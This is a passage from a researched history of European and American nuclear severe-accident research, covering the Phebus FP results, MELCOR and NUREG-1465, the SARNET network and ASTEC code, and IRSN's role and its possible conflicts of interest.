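The NRC joined the programme partly to obtain data for MELCOR. Its research staff reported on the results in research information letters, which set out what new findings may mean for regulation. They issued letters on Phebus in 2000 and 2007, and a third, RIL 1301, probably in 2013, judging by its number. In it, the NRC explained that it needed MELCOR for risk assessments that estimate the release from a damaged plant and the harm outside it, which matter more as a regulator bases more of its decisions on calculated risk.

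The table sorts the main findings by their effect on the calculated release. The NRC gave the direction of the effect for the first three findings. The directions for silver and sump acidity follow from the chemistry the NRC described.

| Finding or change | Consequence in the calculation | Effect on the estimated release |
|---|---|---|
| Caesium leaves the fuel mainly as molybdate | More caesium settles in the cooling circuit, unless the flow is fast | Lower for caesium |
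| Metallic cladding traps little tellurium | More tellurium leaves the core | Higher for tellurium |
| New models of fuel collapse and heat transfer | The core takes longer to break down in some accidents | Higher for volatile elements in those accidents |
| Silver binds iodine in the sump | Less iodine escapes from acidic water | Lower for iodine, if enough silver reaches the water |
| Caesium molybdate keeps water less alkaline than caesium hydroxide does | The sump may become more acidic | Possibly higher for iodine |
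| Painted surfaces return iodine to the air | Gaseous iodine persists even over an alkaline sump | Undetermined |

A more realistic calculation does not necessarily give a lower release. The revised collapse model, together with better modelling of heat transfer, made the core break down more slowly in calculations of some important accidents. The fuel then stayed hot inside the reactor vessel for longer, which gave volatile elements more time to escape.

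The chemical form of caesium affects the estimate in two opposing ways. More caesium stays on the pipe walls as molybdate than as hydroxide, so less reaches the containment. But molybdate is much less effective than hydroxide at keeping the sump alkaline, which could affect iodine. A code that changes only the deposition of caesium would include the first effect and omit the second. The NRC therefore wanted accident analyses to account for caesium molybdate in the sump as well.

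The staff first tried the changes in MELCOR version 1.8.5, then built them into version 1.8.6 and its successors. In the Italian teams' standard calculation of FPT1 with a later version, 2.2, 83% of the iodine and 85% of the caesium left the bundle, close to the measured values. The circuit retained 38% of the released caesium, compared with a measured 48% ± 11 percentage points. This agreement is good, but FPT1 was one of the tests used in developing the code.

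Iodine in the containment was harder to include. When the NRC wrote the letter, MELCOR's iodine model was still based on older Canadian experiments and could not represent the full exchange between paint, air and fine particles. The staff were developing a detailed iodine model outside MELCOR, drawing on the EPICUR and BIP tests. They planned to use it to identify the most important reactions and then add those to MELCOR. They declined to say whether the Phebus findings would raise or lower the iodine source term until the model could account for the different surfaces, paints and radiation levels of a real building.

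### The American source term, NUREG-1465

The same results were relevant to *Accident Source Terms for Light-Water Nuclear Power Plants* (NUREG-1465), which affects plant licences more directly. It specifies how much of each group of elements analysts should assume enters the containment in a core melt accident, and when. Plant owners use it to calculate the radiation doses that staff and the public could receive. The NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.183 explains how to do this in a licence application.

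In the three Phebus tests with a silver-indium-cadmium control rod, usually less than 5% of the iodine entered the containment vessel as gas, which supported the standard assumption.

The NRC's staff proposed two corrections to NUREG-1465. The document grouped molybdenum with ruthenium, palladium and rhodium, metals that mostly stay in the fuel. Since molybdenum escapes with caesium after the cladding begins to react rapidly with steam, the staff recommended a separate group for it. They also concluded that hot fuel releases more tellurium than was assumed in the document.

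FPT3, in which most of the iodine arrived as gas, did not lead to a similar correction. Its boron carbide rod had thin cladding, so some of the boron carbide reacted with steam. Boiling water reactors also use boron carbide, but in control blades that contain much more steel. The NRC expected the melting steel to dissolve all the boron carbide before steam could reach it, so it did not consider FPT3 representative of those reactors. But it thought the result might matter for new water-cooled designs with unusual control materials.

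The letter also weakened the familiar argument that an alkaline sump controls gaseous iodine. But the NRC did not conclude that plant owners could leave out the chemicals that make the water alkaline, and it continued to study how iodine would behave without them.

At the time of the letter, the NRC was preparing a revision of NUREG-1465 based on the improved MELCOR. In October 2023, the NRC issued a revised Regulatory Guide 1.183, which provided plant owners with new release fractions that Sandia had derived from newer MELCOR calculations.

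### French emergency planning and Swiss plant studies

IRSN used the Phebus results to reassess S3, the filtered release on which French emergency plans are based. The main change was to double or triple the estimated organic iodine release for the 1,300- and 1,400-megawatt reactors.

The S3 figures for a 900-megawatt reactor are 0.55% of the core's iodine in organic form and 0.3% in inorganic form, or 0.85% in total. If the larger reactors had started from the same percentages, doubling the organic part alone would raise the total iodine release by roughly 65%, to 1.4%, and tripling it would raise the total by roughly 130%, to 1.95%.

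The French and American responses to the same iodine results differed. IRSN revised a number that emergency planners already used, although it knew that two of the main inputs were weak. The NRC did not give even the direction of the change. Planners need a figure to work with, so IRSN had good reason to supply its best estimate. It also helped to set up the CHIP and EPICUR tests to improve the two inputs.

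In Switzerland, PSI had chosen MELCOR as its main tool for assessing the country's plants because the code can simulate a whole plant. PSI's ISP-46 calculation of FPT1 therefore tested the code and, as far as possible, the working methods it used to assess Swiss reactors. Improvements that the NRC made to MELCOR in response to Phebus could also reach Swiss studies through new versions of the code. By the time of MUSA, PSI was using MELCOR 2.2 with an FPT1 input file from Sandia that PSI staff had converted and updated.

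### After Fukushima

The accident at Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011 made several of these questions more urgent. Regulators in many countries reconsidered filtered vents, which let operators relieve containment pressure while trapping most of the radioactive material. In its letter, the NRC noted that the gaseous iodine in Phebus varied between molecular iodine and organic iodide, and that this might affect the case for filtered venting as an extra layer of protection.

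Analysts also used codes they had tested on Phebus, including ASTEC, MAAP and MELCOR, to reconstruct the accident. The experiments were less help here, because no Phebus bundle reproduced the core of a boiling water reactor, and the codes' estimates of the hydrogen produced varied widely. If the NRC is right about the steel in the control blades, analysts also could not use the high share of gaseous iodine in FPT3 as a guide.

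Concern about spent fuel pools also grew after Fukushima, where operators struggled to confirm that the stored fuel was still under water. The MUSA partners included such pools in their programme and used the lessons from FPT1 to prepare for those calculations. They could practise the method on Phebus data, but Phebus had not tested fuel in air, the condition that matters most if a pool runs dry.

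## How the SARNET network pooled research from 2004 onwards

SARNET started seven months before IRSN ran the last Phebus test in November 2004. The Phebus FP partners had worked together on experiments in one reactor, which provided data they could not get elsewhere. SARNET had no facility of its own, and its members already had laboratories, codes and national budgets. IRSN had to persuade them to plan together and share work that they mostly paid for themselves.

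### Overlapping research and shrinking budgets

Jean-Claude Micaelli of IRSN, the network's first coordinator, said shortly before the launch that many organizations were doing the same kind of research (Times Higher Education, *Severe nuclear accident network to upgrade accident prediction and prevention*, 2004). Some cooperated in pairs or small groups, but specialists had no forum that covered the whole field. National funding for nuclear research was also falling. According to the project description on CORDIS, the members joined forces because they were already facing budget cuts and expected more.

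The European project EURSAFE prepared for SARNET between December 2001 and November 2003 by proposing a permanent network to reduce the largest remaining uncertainties. EURSAFE's priorities also guided the International Source Term Programme.

The European Commission supported SARNET with a type of grant called a network of excellence, which mainly pays organizations to coordinate research that they fund from other sources. Ordinary research grants instead pay for a defined set of experiments or calculations. According to the final report of SARNET2, the network's second phase, the work cost 35.5 million euros over four years, against a planned 38.9 million, and the Commission contributed 5.75 million, or about 16%. Divided equally among the 47 partners, that would be about 31,000 euros a year each, which would not pay for one full-time researcher in most of their countries.

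The Commission's money supported some experiments. Haste and colleagues report that it helped to fund PRELUDE, a series of IRSN tests in which water flooded a bed of hot metal particles. But most of the network's experiments depended on national institutes, power companies or other international projects.

### Members, committees and working time

The table outlines the two phases as described in *Trends in severe accident research in Europe* (Van Dorsselaere and colleagues, 2017), a history by members of the network.

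| | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | April 2004 to September 2008 | April 2009 to March 2013 |
| EU research programme | Sixth Framework Programme | Seventh Framework Programme |
| Partners | 52 | 47 |
| Countries | 21 | 24 |
| Research work packages | 10 | 5 |

Other sources give different numbers of partners. Micaelli, Schwarz and colleagues (2003), in *SARNET*, counted 52 organizations in the plan for the first phase. Times Higher Education reported 49 at the launch: 18 research organizations, 11 private companies, ten universities, four power companies, and six safety authorities or technical support organizations. The CORDIS description gives 51 organizations, but its participant list has 52. *Sustainable Integration of EU Research in Severe Accident Phenomenology and Management*, a summary of the completed phase, also gives 51. Organizations probably joined or withdrew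 between the plan, the contract and the end of the work.

The second phase started with 41 partners, according to CORDIS. The Korean safety institute KINS and the Indian research centre BARC brought the total to 43, the number in ASNR's *SARNET*, a web page about the network. Two Japanese organizations, a Polish research centre and Imperial College London then raised it to 47.

Micaelli described the network as a halo around about seven major partners, which supplied most of the experimental data and the ASTEC code. IRSN shared technical coordination with the CEA, the German organizations GRS and FZK (a research centre in Karlsruhe), and the Swedish university KTH. He thought this structure made the large network manageable because information did not have to flow equally between all its members.

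In the second phase, a ten-member Steering Committee decided strategy. An Advisory Committee of power companies and safety authorities advised it, and a General Assembly gave every partner a chance to comment. The coordinator and the work package leaders managed the daily work.

Micaelli, Haste and colleagues (2005) explain in *Sarnet* that reports on protected experiments went only to members whose own work added significantly to the value of the data, for example by analysing them or developing models. Every member could use the resulting models through ASTEC. The rule gave the owners of expensive facilities a reason to take part, since they received analysis in exchange for their measurements. It also meant that a small organization with few analysts might be able to use a model but not check the data behind it.

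About 250 researchers and 30 doctoral students took part in the second phase, together doing the work of 40 full-time people. That averages about seven and a half weeks per person per year, though the students probably did much more. If all 30 had worked full-time on the network's subjects, the researchers would have averaged only about two weeks a year each. The network's total effort was about half that of Phebus FP, which the JRC estimates at 80 people a year.

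### From a thousand phenomena to six priorities

With so little time per person, the choice of subjects mattered a great deal. The network took its method for choosing them from EURSAFE. *European expert network for the reduction of uncertainties in severe accident safety* describes how 20 organizations listed about 1,000 phenomena that can occur in a severe accident. Experts then judged each one by its importance for safety and by how well researchers understood it. They dropped phenomena that were already well understood or had little effect on safety, and grouped the remaining 106 into 21 research areas.

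A SARNET group repeated the exercise in 2008, according to *Conclusions on severe accident research priorities*, and updated it during the second phase. Van Dorsselaere and colleagues say that the first ranking identified 20 issues for work from 2009. Six had the highest priority:

- cooling an overheated core or the debris from it
- the reaction of molten corium with concrete
- steam explosions when corium falls into water
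- the mixing and burning of hydrogen in the containment
- the effect of air and other oxidizing gases on the source term
- the chemistry of iodine

The ranking allowed the partners to replace ten research work packages with five. The table shows roughly how the old subjects fitted into the new structure.

| First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|
| ASTEC code | ASTEC code |
| Early core damage; late core damage and the reactor vessel | Cooling of corium and debris |
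| Corium outside the vessel | Corium and concrete |
| Hydrogen in the containment; fast interactions in the containment | Containment |
| Release and transport of fission products; aerosols; containment chemistry | Source term |
| Probabilistic studies of core melt accidents | Moved to a separate project, ASAMPSA2 |

The partners could also change their priorities during a phase. In early 2012, after the Fukushima accident, they added spent fuel pools to the research. They compared calculations of what would happen if a pool lost its water. In some, air flow was enough to cool the fuel, while in others the result depended on how much air could get between the assemblies. The codes had been written for reactor cores and could not reliably calculate how air circulates through a pool building, so SARNET2 advised analysts to treat such results with caution.

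SARNET partners also studied the iodine in a reactor's cooling water, which can rise sharply for a time when the reactor shuts down or changes power. This rise would increase the release if a steam generator tube broke. Partners collected measurements from French, British and Hungarian plants, and IRSN analysed earlier experiments. They concluded that the risk was lower than expected, partly because fuel cladding had improved, and that better models were not urgent, so the issue became a lower priority.

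### Corium on concrete: one priority in practice

Once corium has left the reactor vessel, how fast it melts down through the concrete determines when it might break through the containment floor. In most early experiments, only one surface of the test vessel, usually the floor, could melt. Later tests at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States and at the CEA also had a wall that could melt. In these tests, concrete rich in limestone eroded at about the same rate in both directions, as expected, but concrete rich in silica unexpectedly eroded faster sideways than downwards.

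SARNET2 assigned 21 partners to this subject and divided it into four tasks, led by IRSN, the Karlsruhe institute (by then called KIT), KTH and a Bulgarian institute. At Cadarache, the CEA melted real corium materials in its VULCANO facility and varied the concrete between tests.

In June 2009 the CEA tested a concrete with the same ingredients as limestone concrete except carbonates, the compounds that give off carbon dioxide when heated. It eroded faster sideways than downwards, like silica-rich concrete. The even erosion of ordinary limestone concrete therefore probably depends on its carbonates. In 2010 the CEA tested a silica-rich mortar without coarse gravel. The mortar hardly eroded, perhaps because it was too thick to flow easily when molten.

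In July 2012 the experimenters put zirconium metal at the bottom of the cavity so that the heat from its oxidation would stop a thick crust from forming between the corium and the floor. They poured in about 24 kilograms of corium at 2,180 °C, and it eroded the concrete only downwards. This is consistent with the idea that a crust normally protects the floor. But the erosion soon stopped, apparently because the heating system was no longer transferring enough energy to the melt.

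Ten partners also used six codes to calculate two earlier VULCANO tests. For silica-rich concrete, the codes predicted the final cavity shape more accurately when they favoured sideways erosion, either through a user-set factor or through their heat transfer models. The user-set factor has the same weakness as the collapse temperature in ISP-46.

The partners concluded that the difference between the two concretes came mainly from the structure of the boundary between melt and concrete, but they still had no model that could predict the direction of erosion. In their reactor calculations, corium took more than eight days to penetrate a floor of limestone-sand concrete. It might penetrate silica-rich concrete in only a few days, although faster sideways erosion could greatly extend that time. Emergency planners could use the limestone-sand result with some confidence, but the silica-rich result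 was still too uncertain.

The partners met seven times in four years and published a joint review in summer 2013. Most of them chose to keep meeting after the grant ended. Many analysts had taken up the subject because of the ranking, but the new tests came mainly from a few laboratories with the equipment to make and contain corium.

### ASTEC as the store of shared knowledge

When SARNET began, European analysts mostly used American codes to simulate complete accidents. The network's founders wanted a European alternative and chose ASTEC, which IRSN and GRS developed together. CORDIS calls ASTEC the backbone of the network's integration, because members were to put what they learned into it.

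To bring new research into the ASTEC code, partners in one of the work packages first interpreted an experiment and proposed a model. IRSN and GRS then programmed the model and released a new version of the code. Other partners tested that version against experiments and compared its reactor calculations with those of other codes. They reported problems to the developers at user meetings, each attended by about 50 people. Through this process, ASTEC gained models of the reaction of silver with iodine in the sump, the exchange of iodine with paint, and the rates of gas reactions in the cooling circuit, all of which the Phebus results had shown to be important.

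IRSN and GRS sent the second generation of ASTEC to 27 partners. Members tested it against more than 50 experiments and used it for more than 30 calculations of accidents in existing reactor types. SARNET2 reports good results for most subjects. The main exception was the flooding of a badly damaged core, for which ASTEC greatly underestimated the hydrogen produced. Other codes that simulate complete accidents had the same fault because researchers lacked suitable models.

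The second generation of ASTEC was also late in covering some reactors. SARNET2 had planned to release version 2.1 in autumn 2010, but IRSN and GRS released major versions less often to make the code more reliable. They moved some planned features into interim versions and postponed 2.1 to the end of 2014. Until then, ASTEC had no complete model of core damage in boiling water reactors or in Canadian-type reactors, whose fuel lies in horizontal tubes. IRSN therefore had to make simplifying assumptions when it simulated the Fukushima accidents.

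BARC, an outside partner, contributed to the code for Canadian-type reactors. It sent a specialist to IRSN who helped build a model of how the fuel channels heat up and sag. The work gave BARC a tool it needed, since India operates reactors of this type, and gave the European developers an application they had lacked.

ASNR calls ASTEC the European reference code for core melt accidents. European analysts kept using American codes, however, and MELCOR users far outnumbered ASTEC users in the later MUSA exercise on FPT1, so "reference" suggests a more dominant position than ASTEC had there. SARNET gave Europe a second code with a wide range of users, which is useful because comparing two independently written codes can reveal errors in either.

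### The database

The network built a shared database, DATANET, to preserve experimental data, using software from the JRC. Each large laboratory could keep its results on its own computer and control access to them, while members searched for data in a common format. The JRC also offered space to organizations that had little data or no specialist to run a server. By the end of the second phase, the database held results from 265 experiments in 43 facilities, stored on seven partners' computers.

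IRSN added data or reports from EPICUR, CHIP, BECARRE, MOZART and VERCORS, as well as the minutes of the Phebus Steering Committee, from which later researchers can learn why the partners chose a particular test. The CEA's part of the database was still not working when the grant ended. The results missing from the shared archive included those from VULCANO, the network's main new experiments on concrete, though the CEA might add them later.

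### Courses, conferences and exchanges

The network held three courses during the second phase. About 100 students and young researchers attended a week-long course in Pisa in January 2011, and 58 attended a similar course in London in April 2013. A two-day course in Karlsruhe, aimed mainly at managers and senior scientists, had 32 participants. Members also wrote a textbook of about 700 pages, *Nuclear Safety in Light Water Reactors*, published in 2012.

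The network's conference, ERMSAR, began as a meeting for members to report on their joint work. In 2010, 98 people attended it in Bologna. The organizers opened it fully to outsiders in 2012, when 157 people came to Cologne, 42 of them from organizations outside the network.

Young researchers and students could also spend several months at another member's laboratory. In the first phase, 33 people did so, for about three months on average. Most came from Eastern Europe to laboratories in the West, and the most common purpose was to learn ASTEC. In the second phase, SARNET2 approved 22 exchanges, averaging about four months. The participants came from a wider range of countries, and only two exchanges were for ASTEC training. SARNET2 attributes the change to partners' greater experience with the code and to the courses and user meetings that had become available.

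The two totals add up to 55, but Van Dorsselaere and colleagues count 52 exchanges, perhaps because three of those approved in the second phase had not taken place. In that phase the network paid at most 2,000 euros a month towards each visit, so 22 visits of four months would have cost it no more than 176,000 euros, about 3% of the Commission's contribution.

### Testing the claim of success

In their 2017 history of SARNET, Van Dorsselaere and colleagues write that the network proved a success "despite the initial scepticism". ASNR calls it "a real success" on its page. Both judgements come from organizations that ran the network. The history has authors from IRSN, the CEA and five other member organizations, and ASNR has inherited IRSN's work.

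Their evidence includes 101 journal papers and 262 conference papers from the second phase. ASNR gives 93 journal articles, probably because it counts only peer-reviewed ones. SARNET2 also set its own indicators of progress, all of which rose or remained strong: attendance at courses and conferences, publications, exchanges, ASTEC users, stored experiments and website visits.

These numbers show that members were active and increasingly wrote papers together, but not what would have happened without the network. Partners paid about 84% of the cost, and many of the experiments in the final report, including EPICUR and the Canadian iodine tests, belonged to programmes with their own funding. Scientists in those programmes would have published many of the results anyway. The number of papers also does not show whether the findings were right or made any plant or emergency plan safer.

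The European Commission's *Ex-post evaluation of indirect actions under the Euratom Research and Training Programme* (2024) acknowledges the same difficulties in later nuclear research. It covers projects from 2014 to 2020, after SARNET's grants had ended, so it does not assess the network. The Commission wrote it with help from independent experts, who found that most of the programme's indicators counted outputs such as papers and patents, and that the reliability of the data depended on what project coordinators reported about their own work. The evaluators also had no comparable programme elsewhere to judge performance against. Effects on regulation can take five to ten years or more to appear and are difficult to trace to a particular project.

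The network's code comparisons are better evidence than its publication counts because they could reveal failure. In one exercise, partners calculated how steam condensed on a cold plate at the University of Pisa. Their results were good in the first round, and most codes also gave adequate results in the second, which used slower gas flows closer to those in a real containment. In another exercise, partners successfully predicted the peak pressure from burning hydrogen in blind calculations.

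The iodine calculations were much less satisfactory. GRS and six other partners calculated two tests in the THAI vessel, which the experimenters had divided into compartments. In the first test, the predicted concentration of gaseous iodine in the lower compartment was typically 10 to 100 times too high. In the second, no code correctly reproduced the iodine behaviour in every compartment. Different users of the same code also obtained considerably different results. After nine years of cooperation, the network's members could not yet reliably calculate iodine behaviour in a building with several rooms.

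Shared planning also could not guarantee that partners would finish facilities or analyses on time. The network had expected important data on the flooding of debris from PEARL, a large new IRSN facility, but its first tests were not due until after the second grant ended. The smaller PRELUDE facility supplied most of the expected results instead. IRSN also organized a comparison of FPT3 calculations, with 16 participants and eight codes, but lacked the staff to finish the analysis before the grant ended.

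There are some signs that SARNET's work was used in practice. Analysts used ASTEC to assess proposed changes to VVER-440 reactors, a Soviet-designed type used in Central Europe. The CEA tested how well water outside the vessel of such a reactor would remove heat from corium inside it. After Fukushima, EPRI, the research organization of the American power companies, asked SARNET to review its technical report on the accidents, which suggests that the network had a good reputation outside Europe.

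The strongest argument for SARNET is that a small European grant got many organizations to compare their work openly and agree on what to study next, and that they wanted to continue without the grant. How much this sped up the growth of knowledge is unknown.

### Inside NUGENIA

SARNET2 had planned from the start to create a legal entity that could continue after the grant ended, but its partners instead joined an existing one, NUGENIA. This non-profit association under Belgian law had been founded in November 2011 to coordinate research on present-day reactors. It grew out of a network on plant ageing, a working group of SNETP (a broader European platform for nuclear technology) and SARNET itself. By the end of 2016 it had more than 100 members from industry, research, safety organizations and universities.

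SARNET became one of NUGENIA's eight technical areas in mid-2013, with IRSN as its coordinator. Other members led particular subjects, such as KIT for the cooling of corium in the vessel and the Spanish centre CIEMAT for the source term. SARNET also took on emergency planning and the effects of accidents on the environment. It continued the courses, the ranking and the ERMSAR conferences, the ninth of which took place in Prague in March 2019.

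The main change was that the network no longer had a grant for its general activities, so members had to find funds for each new project or contribute their own staff. NUGENIA helped them share ideas and form groups, and gave a quality label to good proposals. The table shows six of the projects that began during or after the move.

| Project | Coordinator | Funding | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASSAM | IRSN | EU grant | Filters and other ways to reduce releases |
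| SAFEST | KIT | EU grant | Coordination of European corium laboratories |
| ALISA | KIT | EU grant | Access to European and Chinese test facilities |
| IVMR | IRSN | EU grant | Keeping corium inside the reactor vessel |
| CoreSOAR | IRSN | Partners' own resources | Review of research on core damage |
| QUESA | GRS | Partners' own resources | Fuel cladding in air and steam |

The two projects without a grant were CoreSOAR and QUESA. CoreSOAR, which had 11 partners, produced the literature review by Haste and colleagues and finished at the end of 2018, about half a year late. Members could evidently keep up this kind of work with their own staff. QUESA involved one experiment, with calculations before and after it. The experiment, however, was to take place at KIT within SAFEST, which had European funding.

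IVMR reflected a shift in priorities after Fukushima. In its 2015 research plan, NUGENIA gave the highest priority to preventing severe accidents and limiting their consequences. One way to limit the consequences is to flood the space around the reactor vessel so that water cools the wall and the corium stays inside. Operators of some small reactors already planned to do this, and IVMR's partners studied whether it would work for reactors of 900 to 1,300 megawatts. In their first calculations, the heat passing through the vessel wall ranged from about 0.5 to more than 3 megawatts per square metre, depending on whether the code treated the melt as one mixture or as separate layers. Van Dorsselaere and colleagues considered the single-mixture assumption unrealistic and warned that many of the other results were high enough to threaten the vessel.

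### SEAKNOT and the position in 2026

NUGENIA's *TA2 UPDATE* (2019) still listed 20 issues of medium to high priority, based on SARNET's 2013 ranking, and announced a new research plan. That year, the coordinators of the severe accident area proposed a project to revise the ranking more thoroughly. That project became SEAKNOT, which has a grant from the European Union. SEAKNOT (2024) traces its origins to EURSAFE and SARNET, and notes that research priorities have rested mostly on expert opinion.

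SEAKNOT's participants still rely on experts but want to make their judgements easier to check. According to SEAKNOT, they identify phenomena from earlier reviews, rankings and projects, then rate each one's importance for safety as low, medium or high. They link importance to specific calculated quantities and judge knowledge separately, from the available data, models and remaining uncertainties. They also plan to run sensitivity studies, which can show whether a supposedly important phenomenon changes a calculation's result, and to keep records complete enough for outsiders to examine each decision.

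This addresses a weakness of the earlier method, which is that specialists who vote on priorities may also run the facilities that would do the work. A written reason for each rating lets regulators and power companies challenge it. SEAKNOT has also listed the experimental facilities available in Europe. The list's *Source term & Fission products* category includes EPICUR, VERDON (the successor to VERCORS) and THAI, so researchers can still study many of the separate questions that Phebus raised, although the reactor is gone.

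Severe accidents now compete for attention with plans for new reactors. SNETP (2026) reports that about 300 people from more than 100 organizations attended its forum in Madrid in March 2026. The main subjects were small and advanced reactors, longer operation of existing plants and non-electric uses of nuclear energy. One of the 12 technical sessions covered safety and licensing, but none was titled "Severe accidents". The sponsors included reactor manufacturers and power companies, among them Westinghouse, Framatome and EDF, and ASNR had a member on the organizing committee.

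Small reactors could create new work for severe accident specialists, because existing models may be less reliable for these reactors' different shapes and cooling systems. The specialists now depend on a mix of European project grants, joint NEA projects and their own institutes' budgets.

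## What allowed a technical support organization to lead, and what limits it

IRSN led Phebus FP, which depended on a single reactor, and then SARNET, which had no facility of its own. It also led the CABRI International Programme, which began in 2000 and studied how fuel rods withstand a sudden jump in reactor power. IRSN failed to launch ST-LOC, the planned successor to Phebus FP. These four cases give some idea of what the institute needed to lead, but because they all involve IRSN, they can't show whether another country's TSO would have succeeded with the same advantages.

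| Possible condition | Phebus FP | SARNET | CABRI | ST-LOC (never run) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce facility | CEA reactor | None | CEA reactor | CEA reactor |
| Permanent expert staff | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Source of the questions | French reactor safety, and a team in need of work | Ranking by many organizations | Earlier tests in which rods failed | Gaps left by Phebus FP |
| State money for the institute | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
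| Partners' contribution | Money in return for data | Mostly their own research | Money in return for data | Too little money |

### A reactor that belonged to the CEA

The French government considered no other reactor in Europe suitable for Phebus FP, so anyone who wanted its data had to work with the organizations at Cadarache. CABRI had less of a monopoly. According to the NEA's *CABRI International Project (CIP)*, Japan runs similar tests in its NSRR reactor and shares them with the partners, and researchers plan others in an American reactor. In SARNET, IRSN could offer its staff's time and the ASTEC code, but no scarce facility.

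IRSN did not control the Phebus reactor. The Autorité environnementale (2021), a public body that reviews environmental impact studies, reports that the decision to stop using the reactor was made in 2007 but does not say who made it. ST-LOC had been due to start that year. IRSN had more control over its smaller laboratories. CHIP and EPICUR belong to CHROMIA, a group of facilities that ASNR now operates. The NEA describes CHROMIA as the basis of the ESTER project.

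### Staff, and the questions that assessment raises

Jean-Christophe Niel, then IRSN's director general, told OPECST, the French parliament's office for scientific and technological assessment, that the institute employed 1,800 people and spent 40% of its budget of about 275 million euros on research, or some 110 million a year (*Audition, ouverte à la presse, de M. Jean-Christophe Niel*, 2019). He added that research helped to attract highly qualified staff. The 80 or so people a year who worked on Phebus FP, including those from partner organizations, would have made up less than 5% of such a workforce. A large permanent institute could keep a team together for the 22 years between the contract and the final test report, which a university group relying on short grants would have struggled to do.

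The same experts also had urgent assessments to carry out. In 2018, assessing the plan to run EDF's 900-megawatt reactors beyond 40 years took the equivalent of 66 full-time people. In the Assemblée nationale's *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de M. Jean-Christophe Niel* (2023), Niel said that corrosion cracking in French plants had forced IRSN to concentrate its staff on that problem, leaving fewer people for other cases. Earlier, IRSN had lacked the staff to finish SARNET's comparison of FPT3 calculations on time.

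Assessment also supplied research questions. At the 2023 hearing Karine Herviou, Niel's deputy, said some research anticipates future needs, while other research responds to a doubt about a particular safety case. Her example of the second kind was research on the seals of the large hatch through which equipment enters a containment building. The seals must stay tight after a core melt, but the operator's file did not show how they would behave under radiation, pressure and heat. IRSN studied them and found that keeping them tight over time was difficult.

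Phebus FP only partly fits this pattern. Its original question about steam generator tubes concerned French reactors, but its planners also wanted to keep a reactor and a team in use. In 2018 HCERES, which evaluates French research bodies, criticized IRSN for steering its research too weakly and for opening its facilities too little to academics. Niel replied that the facilities were very open to foreign partners but less open to French universities. He accepted part of the criticism about steering and moved all the steering work into one directorate in July 2019.

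IRSN's assessment work helps to explain why the Phebus FP results were used in France, since its own assessors needed them. It does not explain why IRSN led the program, because the NRC and the Paul Scherrer Institute also assess reactors but took part as partners.

### State money and partners' money

IRSN's income came mainly from a state subsidy and a contribution that nuclear operators paid under the polluter-pays principle. This income was steady, but Niel gave the same figure of 275 million euros in 2019 and 2023, so inflation had reduced its value.

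This money could support experts and laboratories for decades, but it was not enough to keep a test reactor running. ST-LOC had the staff, the subsidy and a proven reactor, but too little international funding.

Partners will therefore share the cost in return for data only while they think the data are worth the price and cannot get something similar for less. Enough money from partners is the condition that most clearly separates the two reactor programmes that ran from the one that did not.

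### How far IRSN led alone

IRSN shared the leadership of Phebus FP with other organizations. It led much of the analysis, while the CEA ran the reactor and the Joint Research Centre and EDF helped manage the programme.

Until 2002 the institute belonged to the CEA, which made it easier to use a CEA reactor but harder to show that it was independent of the nuclear industry. After the separation it had to coordinate with the CEA, which had different priorities. Niel told OPECST in 2019 that the CEA mainly supported industry and development, while IRSN concentrated on safety and security. Patrick Hetzel, a member of parliament, said people often had the impression that the two ran their research in parallel without enough discussion. Niel answered that the two organizations had set up a joint group on the use of the CABRI and Jules Horowitz reactors, the second of which the CEA was still building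 at Cadarache.

### Research with a utility under assessment

EDF supported the institute's work through the compulsory contribution it paid as a nuclear operator, which gave it no role in any particular experiment. It was also a partner in Phebus FP and helped to pay for and manage the tests. The partnership carries the greater risk, because a partner can influence which questions the researchers study. A utility could benefit, without falsifying any result, just by being unenthusiastic about a test that might lead to expensive changes at its plants.

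IRSN also belonged to ETSON, the network of European TSOs, where it exchanged experience with similar institutes. The IAEA's requirement to guard against conflicts of interest applies here. The decree that created IRSN in 2002 separated its expert work for the state from its expert work for operators. That separation should stop the institute from advising EDF on a safety case and then judging the same case for the regulator. It is less clear what the separation requires of joint research, in which both sides pay for measurements that each will use.

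A TSO has good reason to let operators take part. Niel told OPECST that research was primarily the operators' responsibility. If a TSO refused their money, taxpayers would have to pay more and the researchers might lose access to used fuel and plant data. The difficulty is accepting the operators' contribution without weakening the assessment.

The institute also judged safety cases with evidence it had helped to produce. Niel gave OPECST an example from the life extension of the 900-megawatt reactors. The newer EPR design lets corium spread and cool in a structure beneath the vessel. EDF considered it technically impossible to add this structure to the older reactors, so it proposed flooding the corium with water after the corium reached the concrete floor. IRSN had taken part in tests of corium on concrete, notably in the United States, and then reviewed EDF's argument. It found EDF's evidence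 convincing except for reactors whose floors contained a lot of silica, for which it recommended an extra layer of concrete.

In this case, the institute disagreed with the utility despite their shared experiments, but one example, described by the institute's own director, cannot show how often that happened. A less obvious conflict is that an institute that has spent twenty years on an experiment or a code may be slow to accept that it is misleading, whoever paid for the work. IRSN helped develop the ASTEC code, tested it against its own experiments and could then use it in assessments.

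### How well the safeguards answer the objection

Sharing the data let other specialists challenge IRSN's interpretation. The NRC had access to the same iodine results and drew a more cautious conclusion than IRSN did. Sharing was also a strong safeguard against misreported measurements, because several regulators and laboratories would have had to miss or accept the error. It protected outsiders less well, because some analyses stayed in internal reports for years and independent critics of nuclear power had no role in the programme.

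Having many partners made it harder for EDF to control the programme. The results did not always suit the utility either, since they led IRSN to raise the iodine release it assumed for EDF's larger reactors. But many of the partners came from the same specialist community, and some represented industry. They could correct one another's physics and still share a view of which accidents were worth studying.

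The open comparison of codes in ISP-46 exposed errors in every participant's models. It is the best answer to the concern that IRSN might overrate its own code, although IRSN coordinated the exercise, which used IRSN's own test. It does not show whether IRSN judged a particular EDF plant fairly, because that depends on details that no international exercise covers.

Published opinions address that question more directly, because readers can compare the assessors' advice with the regulator's decision. By 2019 IRSN was producing about 850 opinions and reports a year, most of them public under the 2015 energy transition law. That law came more than a decade after the last Phebus test. For most of Phebus FP, the main protection was scrutiny by other specialists.

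### What the closure of Phebus cost

When Phebus stopped, researchers lost the chance to run integral tests there with air, mixed-oxide fuel or very high-burnup fuel. Separate-effect tests can cover parts of these problems, but they can miss interactions that occur only in a bundle, as the barium results showed. Even so, some of the CEA's own specialists had doubted in 2005 that more integral tests were urgent.

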